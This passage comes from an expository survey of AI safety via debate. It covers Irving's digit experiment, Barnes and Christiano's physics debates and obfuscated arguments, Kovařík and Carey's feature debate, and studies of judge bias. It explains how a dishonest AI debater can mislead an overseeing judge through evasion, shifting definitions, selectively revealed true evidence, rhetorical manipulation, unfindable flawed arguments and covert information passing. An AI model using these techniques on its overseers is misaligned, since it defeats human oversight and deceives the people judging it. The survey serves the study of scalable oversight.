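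In one version, the liar had to name its false digit before anyone revealed a pixel, and the judge decided which of the two named digits was more likely. Irving and colleagues played this version with each of the nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any lie succeeded. In the other version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. The judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose wrong.

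| | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 pixels | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages show how often the true digit won. Commitment helps because the honest debater knows what to refute. If the image shows an 8 and the liar says 3, the honest debater can reveal pixels from the left side of the 8, where a 3 has no ink. If the liar hasn't named a digit, the honest debater has to rule out all nine other digits with the same small number of pixels.

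Commitment also made the order of play less important. With 4 pixels, the honest debater did 17.4 percentage points better moving second than moving first when the liar was uncommitted, but only 2.9 points better when the liar was committed.

Most of the lies that succeeded against a named digit involved 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The honest debater could see blank spots where an 8 would have ink, and showing the judge one of them would have refuted "it's an 8", but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels with ink.

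A search program, rather than a trained model, chose the debaters' moves in this experiment by trying 10,000 continuations per move, with full access to the judge. (Irving and colleagues also averaged three games for each lie to reduce noise in the search. Without this averaging, the committed results were 83.8% and 87.7%.) The experiment therefore approximates perfect play against a fixed judge, in a game where one side simply has more information. It supports the case for commitment but is poor evidence about debates that depend on difficult reasoning.

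### Evasion and shifting definitions

It is harder to hold a debater to a sentence than to a digit. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe in *Writeup* debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in late 2019. The debaters understood a physics problem that the judge found confusing, and one of them had to defend a wrong answer. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. At first the debates were unreliable even with very able judges who spent about an hour on them.

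In free-form debates, dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or answered with questions of their own. One honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent avoided answering by asking what "varying" meant and then raising a different question. The judge struggled to keep track of which objections still needed an answer. The debaters kept repeating their most persuasive arguments instead of narrowing the debate to a point of disagreement.

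Barnes and colleagues therefore wrote the narrowing into the rules. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four short claims, then objects to parts of the other's case. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

A dishonest debater can still make a series of true claims that together suggest something false, so there is no false claim to dispute. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano deal with this by adding to every round the question of which answer is better given these claims. The honest debater can then dispute the inference from the claims to the answer.

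The stricter rules revealed a problem with ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, floating in a tub, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub doesn't overflow because the air no longer displaces any. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the iceberg doesn't displace more. The dishonest debater could use the first meaning to defend the premise and the second to defend the conclusion. Explaining this trick to the judge took many words and did not reliably work.

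### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues' remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent saved at an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which part of its argument later came under attack, so it cannot pick the most convenient meaning. The questioner can ask several times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same name for Bob's pointing to a faulty step, which doesn't involve saved copies.)

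In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask a copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says no, the honest debater attacks the step from more displacement to overflowing, and if it says yes, the claim that displacement increases. If it gives different answers at different times, the judge can see the contradiction. A copy may also refuse to answer clearly, and Barnes and colleagues could only hope that the judge would hold this against the debater it was copied from.

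In another example, a debate about primes, a dishonest debater claimed that there are 2 primes "between 5 and 10". This is true if the range includes 5, but then 5 is counted twice, because it is also in the count of primes up to 5. If the range excludes 5, it contains only one prime, 7. Cross-examination makes the debater choose a meaning without knowing which objection is coming.

Barnes pointed out in an interview with Filan (2021) that saving a copy of a debater is easy with software but impossible with people. With human debaters, the team instead went back whenever someone gave an unexpected answer, fixed that answer and replayed the debate from there. This works only if people don't keep going back to avoid losing. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples but report no accuracy figures for it.

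In theory, cross-examination greatly increases what debate can do. Ordinary debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with enough memory to hold one transcript could find the winner by trying every possible debate in turn. The halving method fails when a computation's memory is too large to write down in the debate, because Alice can then describe the halfway state only vaguely. Some states that fit her description may follow from the start of the disputed stretch and others may lead to its end, even if none does both. Bob cannot tell which half to dispute until he knows which state Alice means.

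Barnes and colleagues argue that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof in exponential time. Such a proof may be exponentially long. For example, a short rule might describe a map with 2¹⁰⁰ regions, and Alice might claim that three colours are enough to colour it so that no neighbours match. Nobody could write out the colouring, but Bob can ask a saved copy of Alice for the colour of any region. If no valid colouring exists, any colouring Alice has in mind must give two neighbours the same colour. Bob asks one copy about one of these regions and a second copy about the other, and the judge compares the answers. Bob needs two copies because a single copy, asked about both regions, could name two different colours.

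Alice might try to avoid this by having no fixed colouring in mind. But her copies answer separately, so if Bob asks several of them about the same region, they will probably contradict one another. In effect, cross-examination makes Alice commit to an enormous proof, even though the judge reads only a few words of it.

Bob cannot question copies about all 2¹⁰⁰ regions, so he has to know in advance where the conflict is. Barnes and colleagues assume that he does, because the debaters are copies of the same model and each knows everything the other knows. This is a much stronger requirement than equal skill. A different model with equal skill might not know which colours Alice's copies would name.

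Cross-examination may also make training unstable. A debater does best when its answers match those of its own copies but its opponent, which is also a copy, cannot predict them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies and team-mates lose unless they make the same move. They think this game has no equilibrium, which would leave training without a stable point.

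Like the PSPACE theorem, the extension to NEXP assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real systems could debate with less by representing huge arguments compactly and expanding only the disputed parts for the judge. They came to think this was too optimistic after further debates between people, in which dishonest debaters made obfuscated arguments whose flaws neither side could find.

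## How a limited judge can be misled by evenly matched debaters

Unlimited computing power lets a debater find the right rebuttal, but it doesn't give the judge time to hear everything relevant to the question. In 2019, Kovařík and Carey built a model that isolates this problem. Both debaters know everything, play perfectly and never state a falsehood, and the judge calculates correctly from each fact it hears. The winning answer can still have the largest possible error.

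### A debate made of facts

In this model, called feature debate, the world is an endless list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1. The answer to a question is a number *f*, also from 0 to 1, that depends on the features. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The debaters see every feature. Before the debate, the judge knows only how probable each possible world is. The game has four steps.

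1. Both debaters state an answer at the same time.
2. A random draw decides who speaks first. The debaters then take turns revealing the value of one feature, until each has revealed *N* of them.
3. The judge averages *f* over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighting each world by its probability. This average, *b*, is the judge's final belief.
4. If the answers were *a*₁ and *a*₂, debater 1 receives |*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|, and debater 2 receives the same amount with the opposite sign.

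If debater 1 answers 0.9, debater 2 answers 0.2, and the judge ends at 0.7, debater 1 receives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and wins because its answer is closer to the judge's. A debater gains nothing by lying about a feature, because the opponent can object and the judge can check one feature per debate. Debaters can therefore mislead the judge only by choosing which true features to reveal.

The error of a debate is the distance between the winning answer and the true value of *f*. In equilibrium, a truth-promoting debate has zero error in every possible world, and an ε-truth-promoting debate has an error of at most ε.

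Once the debaters have given different answers, one wants to raise the judge's belief *b* and the other wants to lower it. Whoever speaks second has an edge, so *b* ends at a low value if the debater trying to raise it speaks first, and at a high value if that debater speaks second. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers are exactly those between these two values. The debaters therefore do best by predicting what the judge will believe, whether or not it is true.

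If *f* depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them, whatever the other does. The judge then knows the true value, and the debate is truth-promoting. This guarantee fails when *f* depends on *N* + 1 features, where the error can be 1 in the worst case and, for some questions, averages 1/2 over all possible worlds.

### Three hard questions

Suppose a shipment of vaccine is usable only if all four of its refrigerators stayed cold, and they all did. Each debater can reveal three temperature logs. The honest debater shows that three refrigerators stayed cold, while the opponent reveals logs from other shipments. If the judge initially gave each refrigerator an even chance of staying cold, the judge's final belief *b* that the shipment is usable is 0.5. If the judge gave each only one chance in ten, *b* is 0.1, and both debaters do best to answer 0.1 although the truth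 is 1. Kovařík and Carey get the maximum error by making the required values so improbable that the judge's belief stays at 0 until the last one appears. They call such questions unfair because one side has to establish every feature, while the other only has to avoid helping.

Other questions keep the judge uncertain until the end. One example is a lamp with several switches, each of which reverses it, so that the lamp is on when an odd number of switches are up (an exclusive-or). If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the judge's belief that the lamp is on stays at 1/2 until the last switch is known, because that switch could still reverse the answer. With *N* + 1 switches, either debater can prevent the judge from seeing them all. Both debaters then answer 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 whether the lamp is on or off.

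A small change makes the judge confident as well as wrong. Suppose there are 11 switches, each with a 1% chance of being up, but they all happen to be up. At first the judge is 90% sure that the lamp is off. A debater reveals that one switch is up, and the judge becomes 91% sure that the lamp is on. After the next one is revealed, the judge is 92% sure that the lamp is off. Each statement surprises the judge, who always sides with the last speaker.

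The opponent can use up the honest debater's turns by revealing evidence that is true but misleading. Suppose the question is whether a medicine is safe for a patient, and the honest debater needs six features to show that it is. The opponent reveals that the patient takes a second drug that makes the medicine dangerous. The judge's belief that the medicine is safe drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to restore it by revealing that the doctor has already stopped the second drug. If each side has ten turns, five such distractions leave the honest debater one turn short. If each explanation takes two turns, three distractions are enough.

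These results depend heavily on the rule that debaters may reveal only single features. The halving method from the prime-counting debate would solve the lamp question even with 1,024 switches, because ten splits would narrow the dispute to one switch. In the vaccine debate, the honest debater could claim that all four refrigerators stayed cold and challenge the opponent to name one that didn't. Kovařík and Carey think that making such high-level claims and holding debaters to them is critical to debate's success. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proofs that little reading is needed also rely on such claims. But the judge then has to treat an unanswered challenge as decisive, which the judge in feature debate would not do.

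### Taking selected evidence for random evidence

A judge who thought about the debaters' motives could have answered the vaccine question without the fourth log. The opponent had seen every log, had three turns, and needed to reveal only one warm refrigerator to win. Since it didn't reveal one, the judge could have inferred that there wasn't one. The judge in feature debate is what Milgrom and Roberts would call unsophisticated. It misses this inference because it treats the revealed features as if they had been chosen at random.

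Opposed interests can protect such a decision-maker in their model, but they protect this judge less well because the debaters have limited turns. A debater who has the missing fact may have no turn left to reveal it.

The two sides' omissions can sometimes cancel each other out. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes an earlier model in which two litigants pay to produce evidence for a jury that treats the selected record as random. When both produce evidence, the jury makes the decision it would have made with full information. The vaccine debate lacks this balance, since one side needs four facts and the other needs none.

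### When a short debate comes close

Kovařík and Carey also find cases in which the debate gives a nearly correct answer before the judge has heard everything. One is independent evidence, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, learning one item tells you nothing about the others. Each item then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, so the judge can add up points. Let one point stand for a doubling of the odds. Suppose the odds start even, the evidence for "yes" consists of items worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and the evidence for "no" consists of four items worth 2 points each. Both debaters reveal their strongest items first:

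| Items per side | Points for yes | Points for no | Judge's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 67% |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 20% |

In the last round, the "yes" debater has nothing relevant left to reveal. The right answer is 20%, so a short debate can favour the side with a few striking items over the side with many moderate ones, even when the evidence is independent. But the judge can tell how large the error might be. After three rounds, one of the seven items is still hidden, and it is worth at most 2 points because the debaters began with their strongest items.

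The other favourable case is a question in which each successive feature matters less. Suppose the answer can vary by at most 1, with the first feature accounting for at most half of that, the second for at most a quarter, and so on. Each argument now reveals one binary digit of a feature. Either debater can limit the judge's error by revealing the most important digits first. Kovařík and Carey's proof implies that the error is at most 1/16 after 21 arguments from each side and at most about 1/170 after 55, even if the answer depends on infinitely many features.

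Neither case has the sudden reversals of the lamp question, where one late fact can overturn everything before it. Many practical questions probably fall in between. Kovařík and Carey do not establish which real debates have independent evidence and which have distractions.

### The advantage of speaking last

A developer usually can't measure a debate's error, because nobody knows the right answer. Reversing the speaking order provides an indirect test. If the judge's final belief is 0.3 when one debater speaks last and 0.7 when the other does, every answer between 0.3 and 0.7 is optimal. At least one of those answers must be wrong by 0.2 or more. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest that if reversing the order significantly changes the rewards, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

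Irving and colleagues propose a similar check, asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If the last statement still swings the judge to the other side, the debate isn't working. Their experiment with handwritten digits fits this pattern, because making the liar name a digit reduced the advantage of moving second and helped the honest debater win.

Although this test can reveal a bad debate, a small advantage doesn't show that a debate is good. In the vaccine debate, and in the lamp debate with evenly balanced switches, the order makes no difference and the answer is still wrong. A judge with a fixed prejudice would also pass the test.

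### Human judges

Kovařík and Carey's judge has the right expectations before the debate and updates them correctly, but people often do neither. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's beliefs rather than by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob's rebuttal may depend on premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. The debate follows only one line of argument, so Bob may have no room to establish those premises.

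In the points example, a wrong starting belief gives the liar a head start. A judge who begins three points too favourable to "yes" needs three extra points of evidence for "no", which the honest side may have in a long enough debate. Belief bias can be worse if it also makes the judge discount the evidence, because further evidence of the same kind may then make little difference.

Human judges seem able to change their minds. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges who doubted the scientific consensus on COVID-19. Their accuracy on factual claims about the disease rose from 62.0% to 69.0% after debate, and from 59.3% to 64.3% after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*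 reports a similarly encouraging result for people, though not for the AI models that would have to judge most debates.

A judge's beliefs about the AI system also matter. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to questions on subjects such as contract law and surgery, then let them research the answers online. The freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing this research, even when the answers were wrong. The experiment didn't include debates with several turns, in which an opponent might have corrected their mistaken confidence. But a judge who expects the system to be right may read even contrary evidence as support.

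Style can also move a verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, to use jargon, to contain fallacies, or to exploit anchoring, the tendency to cling to the first information one receives. Each of 369 people judged one debate. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

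This is good evidence that style affects human judges, but it is weaker evidence against debate. Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the new fallacies or padding. They also kept only rewritten debates that had shifted at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction. Because the techniques helped both sides, two evenly matched debaters might both use them, and the effects might cancel out. Honesty loses its advantage only if rhetoric helps lies more than it helps the truth, or if it distracts the judge from the evidence.

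The judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing a trick may protect judges against it, in which case an opponent could help by pointing it out. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and judges who had decided against a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

The same data cannot separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But each story always had the same order, with the culprit's accuser going first in two stories and second in the other two. The culprits may have been easier to identify in the first pair. A proper test would hold each debate in both orders.

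### Concepts the judge lacks and evidence that belongs together

A judge can sometimes check an inference without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Suppose the debaters agree that a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that this forgetful functor is unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still conclude that the object is unique. But much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody can reduce to rules a judge could check this way. A debater who wanted to rely on an unfamiliar method, such as a new kind of statistical reasoning, would first have to convince the judge that the method is sound, which may be impossible.

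Evidence that the judge has to weigh as a whole creates a different problem, because a debate follows one line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest having one debater summarise all the evidence and letting the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the judge can combine the parts by a simple operation such as addition, as in the example with points, but they are not sure it works in general.

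Correlated evidence can mislead a limited judge. Suppose ten newspapers report the same event, and each report alone would double the odds that it happened. Together, the reports multiply the odds by 1,024 if they are independent, but only by two if all ten copied one news agency. An honest debater can expose copying with a single fact. But if the reporters spoke to some of the same witnesses, every report may be accurate, and no single fact would show the judge how much to discount the reports. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

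Even when a judge reaches the right verdict, a debater may have used the debate to pass along unrelated information. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that wants both to win and to convey such information. Under the rules they analyse, the debater must report a series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies, so the debater can distort each report slightly without losing. An opponent rewarded only for changing the verdict has no reason to object to small distortions that don't change it. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They measure how much information is conveyed, not whether a person would notice it or be deceived by it.

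### Improving the judge

Irving and colleagues do not think judges have to be perfect. They suggest, based on the PSPACE theorem, that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve. If human judges fall below that level, several measures might help.

Taking a majority vote among several judges helps only if each judge usually sides with the truth. If five judges err independently and each sides with the truth in 70% of debates, the majority does so in 84%. If each does so in only 40%, the majority's rate falls to 32%. Judges who share a prejudice will make the same mistakes, so the gain from voting may be smaller than the first example suggests.

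Giving better judges more weight could make honesty a winning strategy where it would otherwise lose, if developers can identify those judges. Irving and colleagues cite research in which people's cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted their belief bias. They also suggest comparing judges with the majority, but that would penalise judges who resist a common prejudice.

Better instructions or training could improve the judges. Irving and colleagues cite evidence that people score higher on science tests when they are asked what is known instead of what they believe. Studies disagree about whether time pressure makes belief bias worse. In the detective stories, judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues think this focus could help judges, but they did not test whether telling people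 to look for physical evidence improves their verdicts. Training would also have to carry over from practice questions with known answers to questions whose answers nobody can check.

The debaters will also try to influence the judge's biases. An honest debater can warn the judge about a prejudice that a liar can exploit. Irving and colleagues note that this influence helps only if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify.

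### Admitting ignorance

If the judge can't be good enough for every question, debate should at least fail visibly. Irving and colleagues would instruct the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the admission is justified. Suppose the debaters argue about who would win a long board game, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice can say that 100 moves won't settle it. Bob then plays to win quickly while Alice plays to delay, and if she survives for 100 moves, she has justified her answer.

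This makes some of the failures Kovařík and Carey describe much less harmful. In the lamp debate with evenly balanced switches, both debaters answer 1/2. This is an error of 1/2 in the model, but a user could read it as "we can't tell" and not be misled. In the vaccine debate, Alice could truthfully argue that three logs are not enough to answer a question about four refrigerators.

Admitting ignorance helps Alice less when the judge is confident in a false answer, because the judge will probably see the admission as evasive. The standard of justification is also hard to set. If it is too low, debaters can plead ignorance about everything, which developers would notice. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater should have admitted ignorance but its opponent cannot show why.

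### Allowing for errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes changing the debate rules instead of the judge. It assumes that human judgments are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim, and Bob may overrule the judge on any questions he chooses, up to that fraction. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive any set of errors within that limit.

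This protects the judge from a liar who relies on a few mistaken judgments, but some true claims will also lose. Alice could no longer defend an exact count of the primes in a huge range, because Bob could overrule the judge on a single number and change the total. Li and colleagues are suspicious of such fragile arguments for a similar reason. If a claim depends on a majority of papers and 50 of 99 support it, one misjudged paper reverses the conclusion.

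The proposal also has to specify which questions the fraction refers to. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could steer every dispute into that 1%. Developers can see which questions the debaters bring to the judge, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known answers. The reply was that, for at least some questions, people's answers can be compared with better ones from larger teams with more time and expertise. Developers could also raise ε until debate stops making progress on useful work, then reduce it slightly. This would make ε about as cautious as useful work allows, but people's actual error rate could still be higher.

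## False arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

In Kovařík and Carey's model, the debaters know everything and only the judge is limited. Real debaters have limits too, which leads to what is probably the most serious objection to the claim that honesty wins. A dishonest debater can defend a false answer with a long argument that contains a wrong step neither debater can identify. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater knows that the answer is false, and therefore that the argument contains a flaw, but cannot show the judge where. Equal skill doesn't help, because neither debater can find the flaw and only the honest one needs to.

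Buhl and colleagues consider obfuscated arguments the main reason a debate might reach a different verdict than a full examination of the same argument would.

### A number nobody can factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, and finding those primes would take far more computing power than anyone has. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether this number has any prime factors smaller than itself. Bob, who is honest, says it does. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so Bob runs one and offers a proof that the test is reliable.

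Alice, who is lying, picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above *X*. If both claims were true, the number would have no prime factors. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but he is supposed to be unable to tell which.

Taken literally, this version is too easy for Bob. One of the two primes is smaller than the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is larger, so wherever Alice puts *X*, Bob can name a claim that must be false. Alice can repair her argument by considering only numbers up to the square root, because every number that isn't prime has a prime factor in that range. Now exactly one of her claims is false, and Bob cannot tell whether the factor lies below *X* or between *X* and the square root. If he could always answer such questions, he could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range, and 1,024 answers would be enough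 because the square root is less than 2¹⁰²⁴.

Halving worked in the prime-counting debate because Bob knew which of Alice's counts was wrong. When neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, Bob has to guess at every split which half contains it.

In a version from the post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Alice can also divide the range into many intervals at once and claim that none of them contains a factor. Writing these claims takes her very little effort, but Bob has to search the intervals one by one. Suppose there are 1,000 intervals, one of Alice's claims is false, and Bob has enough computing power to search 50. He finds the flaw 5% of the time. With ten times as much computing power, he would still miss it half the time.

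### Building the argument without knowing the flaw

Barnes and Christiano describe a method that Alice can use without knowing where the mistake in her argument will end up. She picks a supporting claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. The claim must also sound like something an honest debater would say and lend real support to the answer. She asserts the claim and that her answer follows from it, then defends each assertion by the same method.

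They give an example from formal logic, which is easiest to follow one split at a time. To defend a claim *P*, Alice chooses an unrelated statement *B* that neither debater can settle, and asserts two things:

- Claim 1: *B* implies *P*.
- Claim 2: if claim 1 is true, then *P* is true.

*P* follows from these two claims together. In logic, "*B* implies *P*" is false only when *B* is true and *P* is false, which gives the following results:

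| | *B* is true | *B* is false |
|---|---|---|
| *P* is true | Both claims are true | Both claims are true |
| *P* is false | Only claim 1 is false | Only claim 2 is false |

If *P* is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, and nobody can say which without knowing whether *B* is true. Alice can split both claims again, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. To trace the falsehood down from *P*, Bob would have to settle ten statements that neither debater can settle.

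Barnes told Filan that an argument of this kind doesn't have to look like cryptography. A liar can make a series of confusing claims about physics and keep supporting them with further claims, until there must be a mistake somewhere but nobody can find it.

### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in OpenAI's physics debates, after the team had added its rules against evasion and ambiguity. The team also required each judge to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so the judges were attentive but still found the debate questions hard.

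Even under the improved rules, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano published three examples, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of claims, with the answer at the top and supporting claims branching out below. At the early branches, Barnes and Christiano could not tell which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by checking every claim.

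These arguments undermined one of the team's rules, which required debaters to give up a small part of their score to choose which claim the debate would examine next. The team expected honest debaters to regain these points, because they would know where the real mistake was and could steer the debate towards it. Liars would have no real mistake to find, so they would keep losing points. But an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument doesn't know where the mistake is, so they may lose points too.

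Irving and others had already pointed out that the best play might require more computing power than the debaters have. The physics debates suggested that people could exploit this limit in ordinary language, on questions unrelated to cryptography.

### Why the judge cannot just distrust long arguments

The judge could refuse to believe any long argument that would fail if a single step were wrong, but honest arguments can have this weakness too. An honest debater may have reached the answer through an intuition or shortcut that the judge has no reason to accept. The debater then has to replace it with many explicit steps, and the resulting argument may look nothing like the reasoning that produced the answer.

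Barnes and Christiano also drew trees for honest arguments. In one set of examples, each tree had around 30 claims and was still less than half complete. At the ends of the branches, where the judge would have to decide, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

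Small differences in how likely each step is to be right can decide the whole debate. Suppose an honest argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, with independent chances of error. If each step is 99.99% likely to be right, the whole argument is 99% likely to be right, but if each step is 99% likely, the whole argument is only 37% likely. A dishonest opponent can therefore attack a sound argument without naming a mistake, by saying that every step has a 1% chance of being wrong. An honest opponent of an obfuscated argument has to say much the same thing.

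Checking some of the steps barely helps. Suppose the judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw, then checks 50 steps at random and finds them all correct. A flawed argument would pass this test 95% of the time, so the judge should be only about 51% confident that the argument is sound.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA-2048 argument would fool a judge in practice. A proof that a primality test works is much easier to check than RSA-2048 is to factor. If Alice claims that Bob's proof contains a mistake but cannot find it, her failure is good evidence that there isn't one, and Bob may be able to explain this to the judge. The danger arises when the honest debater cannot persuade the judge that an opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

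### From PSPACE to MA

The PSPACE theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a smaller class called MA.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who may have unlimited computing power, gives Arthur a written proof that the answer to a question is "yes". Arthur has polynomial time to check it and may toss coins, for example to decide which parts to test. A problem is in MA if Arthur can check proofs in a way that meets two conditions:

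- If the answer is "yes", some proof convinces him with a probability of at least 2/3.
- If the answer is "no", no proof convinces him with a probability above 1/3.

MA is a version of NP in which the checker may use randomness and is occasionally wrong. The checker can make the risk of error as small as he likes by repeating the check. PSPACE contains MA, and most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger.

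With limited debaters, the argument has to be small enough for them to check, or so robust that it could be wrong only if it contained many flaws. Barnes and Christiano point out that if the debaters can check every step, they could instead write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate human judges look for mistakes. Debate might still help with arguments too long for people to read, provided they are small relative to the computing power used in training. The more recent proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that a judge needs to read very little also assumes unlimited debaters, and they leave the case of limited debaters as an open problem.

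This could exclude much of what an AI system knows. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they couldn't write an equally convincing argument, in a reasonable time, that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, the halving method could test this. One debater would say how well the rule did on each half of the training data, and the other would dispute one of the figures. But an efficient model won't have recorded how the rule did on every example, so neither debater would know which figure was wrong.

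### Testing whether the argument is suspect

A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. According to the reply, this was the obvious next step, but the honest debater's reasons might be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, without being able to prove it. Barnes said she might notice that an argument looked fishy in a debate about mechanics, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

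*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a more concrete test, in which Bob checks whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy wrongly says no, he can reveal the factor.

For this to work, the copy must be unable to tell Bob's questions from those that arise in the debate. Otherwise Alice can admit ignorance when he tests her and claim knowledge when he doesn't. Bob also needs to make hard questions that he knows the answers to, which isn't always possible. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles an input so that nobody can recover it from the result. If the question is which input produces a result fixed in advance, Bob has no easy way to prepare an example. He can prepare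 one if he is allowed to choose the result, by scrambling an input of his own and asking Alice to recover it.

A commenter noted that even when Bob can make such questions, Alice could answer "I don't know" to all of them. Her ignorance would count against her only if the judge had reason to think Bob's questions were about as hard as those in her argument. The reply accepted this and said nobody had found a useful way to state that assumption formally.

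A developer could also stop matching the debaters evenly, giving each one extra computing power in turn to see whether the winning answer changes. If the task is to find the best possible plan, for example, Alice may present the best one she has found so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. Extra computing power helps when a little more work produces a slightly better plan, but it doesn't help with RSA-2048, because a debater who has searched half the intervals may still have found no factor.

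### Complete arguments and robust arguments

Another commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post proposed that each debater write out a detailed argument before the debate. The opponent could then quote any passage that seemed unsupported, and the debater who wrote it would have to point to the sentences that supported it. According to the reply, this would work and was close to how the team imagined running debates in practice. But it works only for arguments short enough to write down in full, so it doesn't get beyond the complexity class MA.

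Writing everything down can also take a lot of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a piece of software. In an ordinary debate, a second system might question one function, then one step inside that function, until the judge only has to check which version of a software library is in use. If the first system had to write everything out, it would need to document every part of the code thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

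A more promising approach is to accept only arguments whose conclusions would still hold despite a few errors. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim is true if a majority of 99 papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks ten of those 66 at random, he has about a 96% chance of finding an error. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, she may be wrong about just one, and Bob would have only a 20% chance of finding it with ten checks.

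A judge who requires robust arguments will reject some true claims, because the only arguments for them are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss in their debate rules for handling obfuscated arguments, since those rules cannot distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones.

### How strong the evidence is

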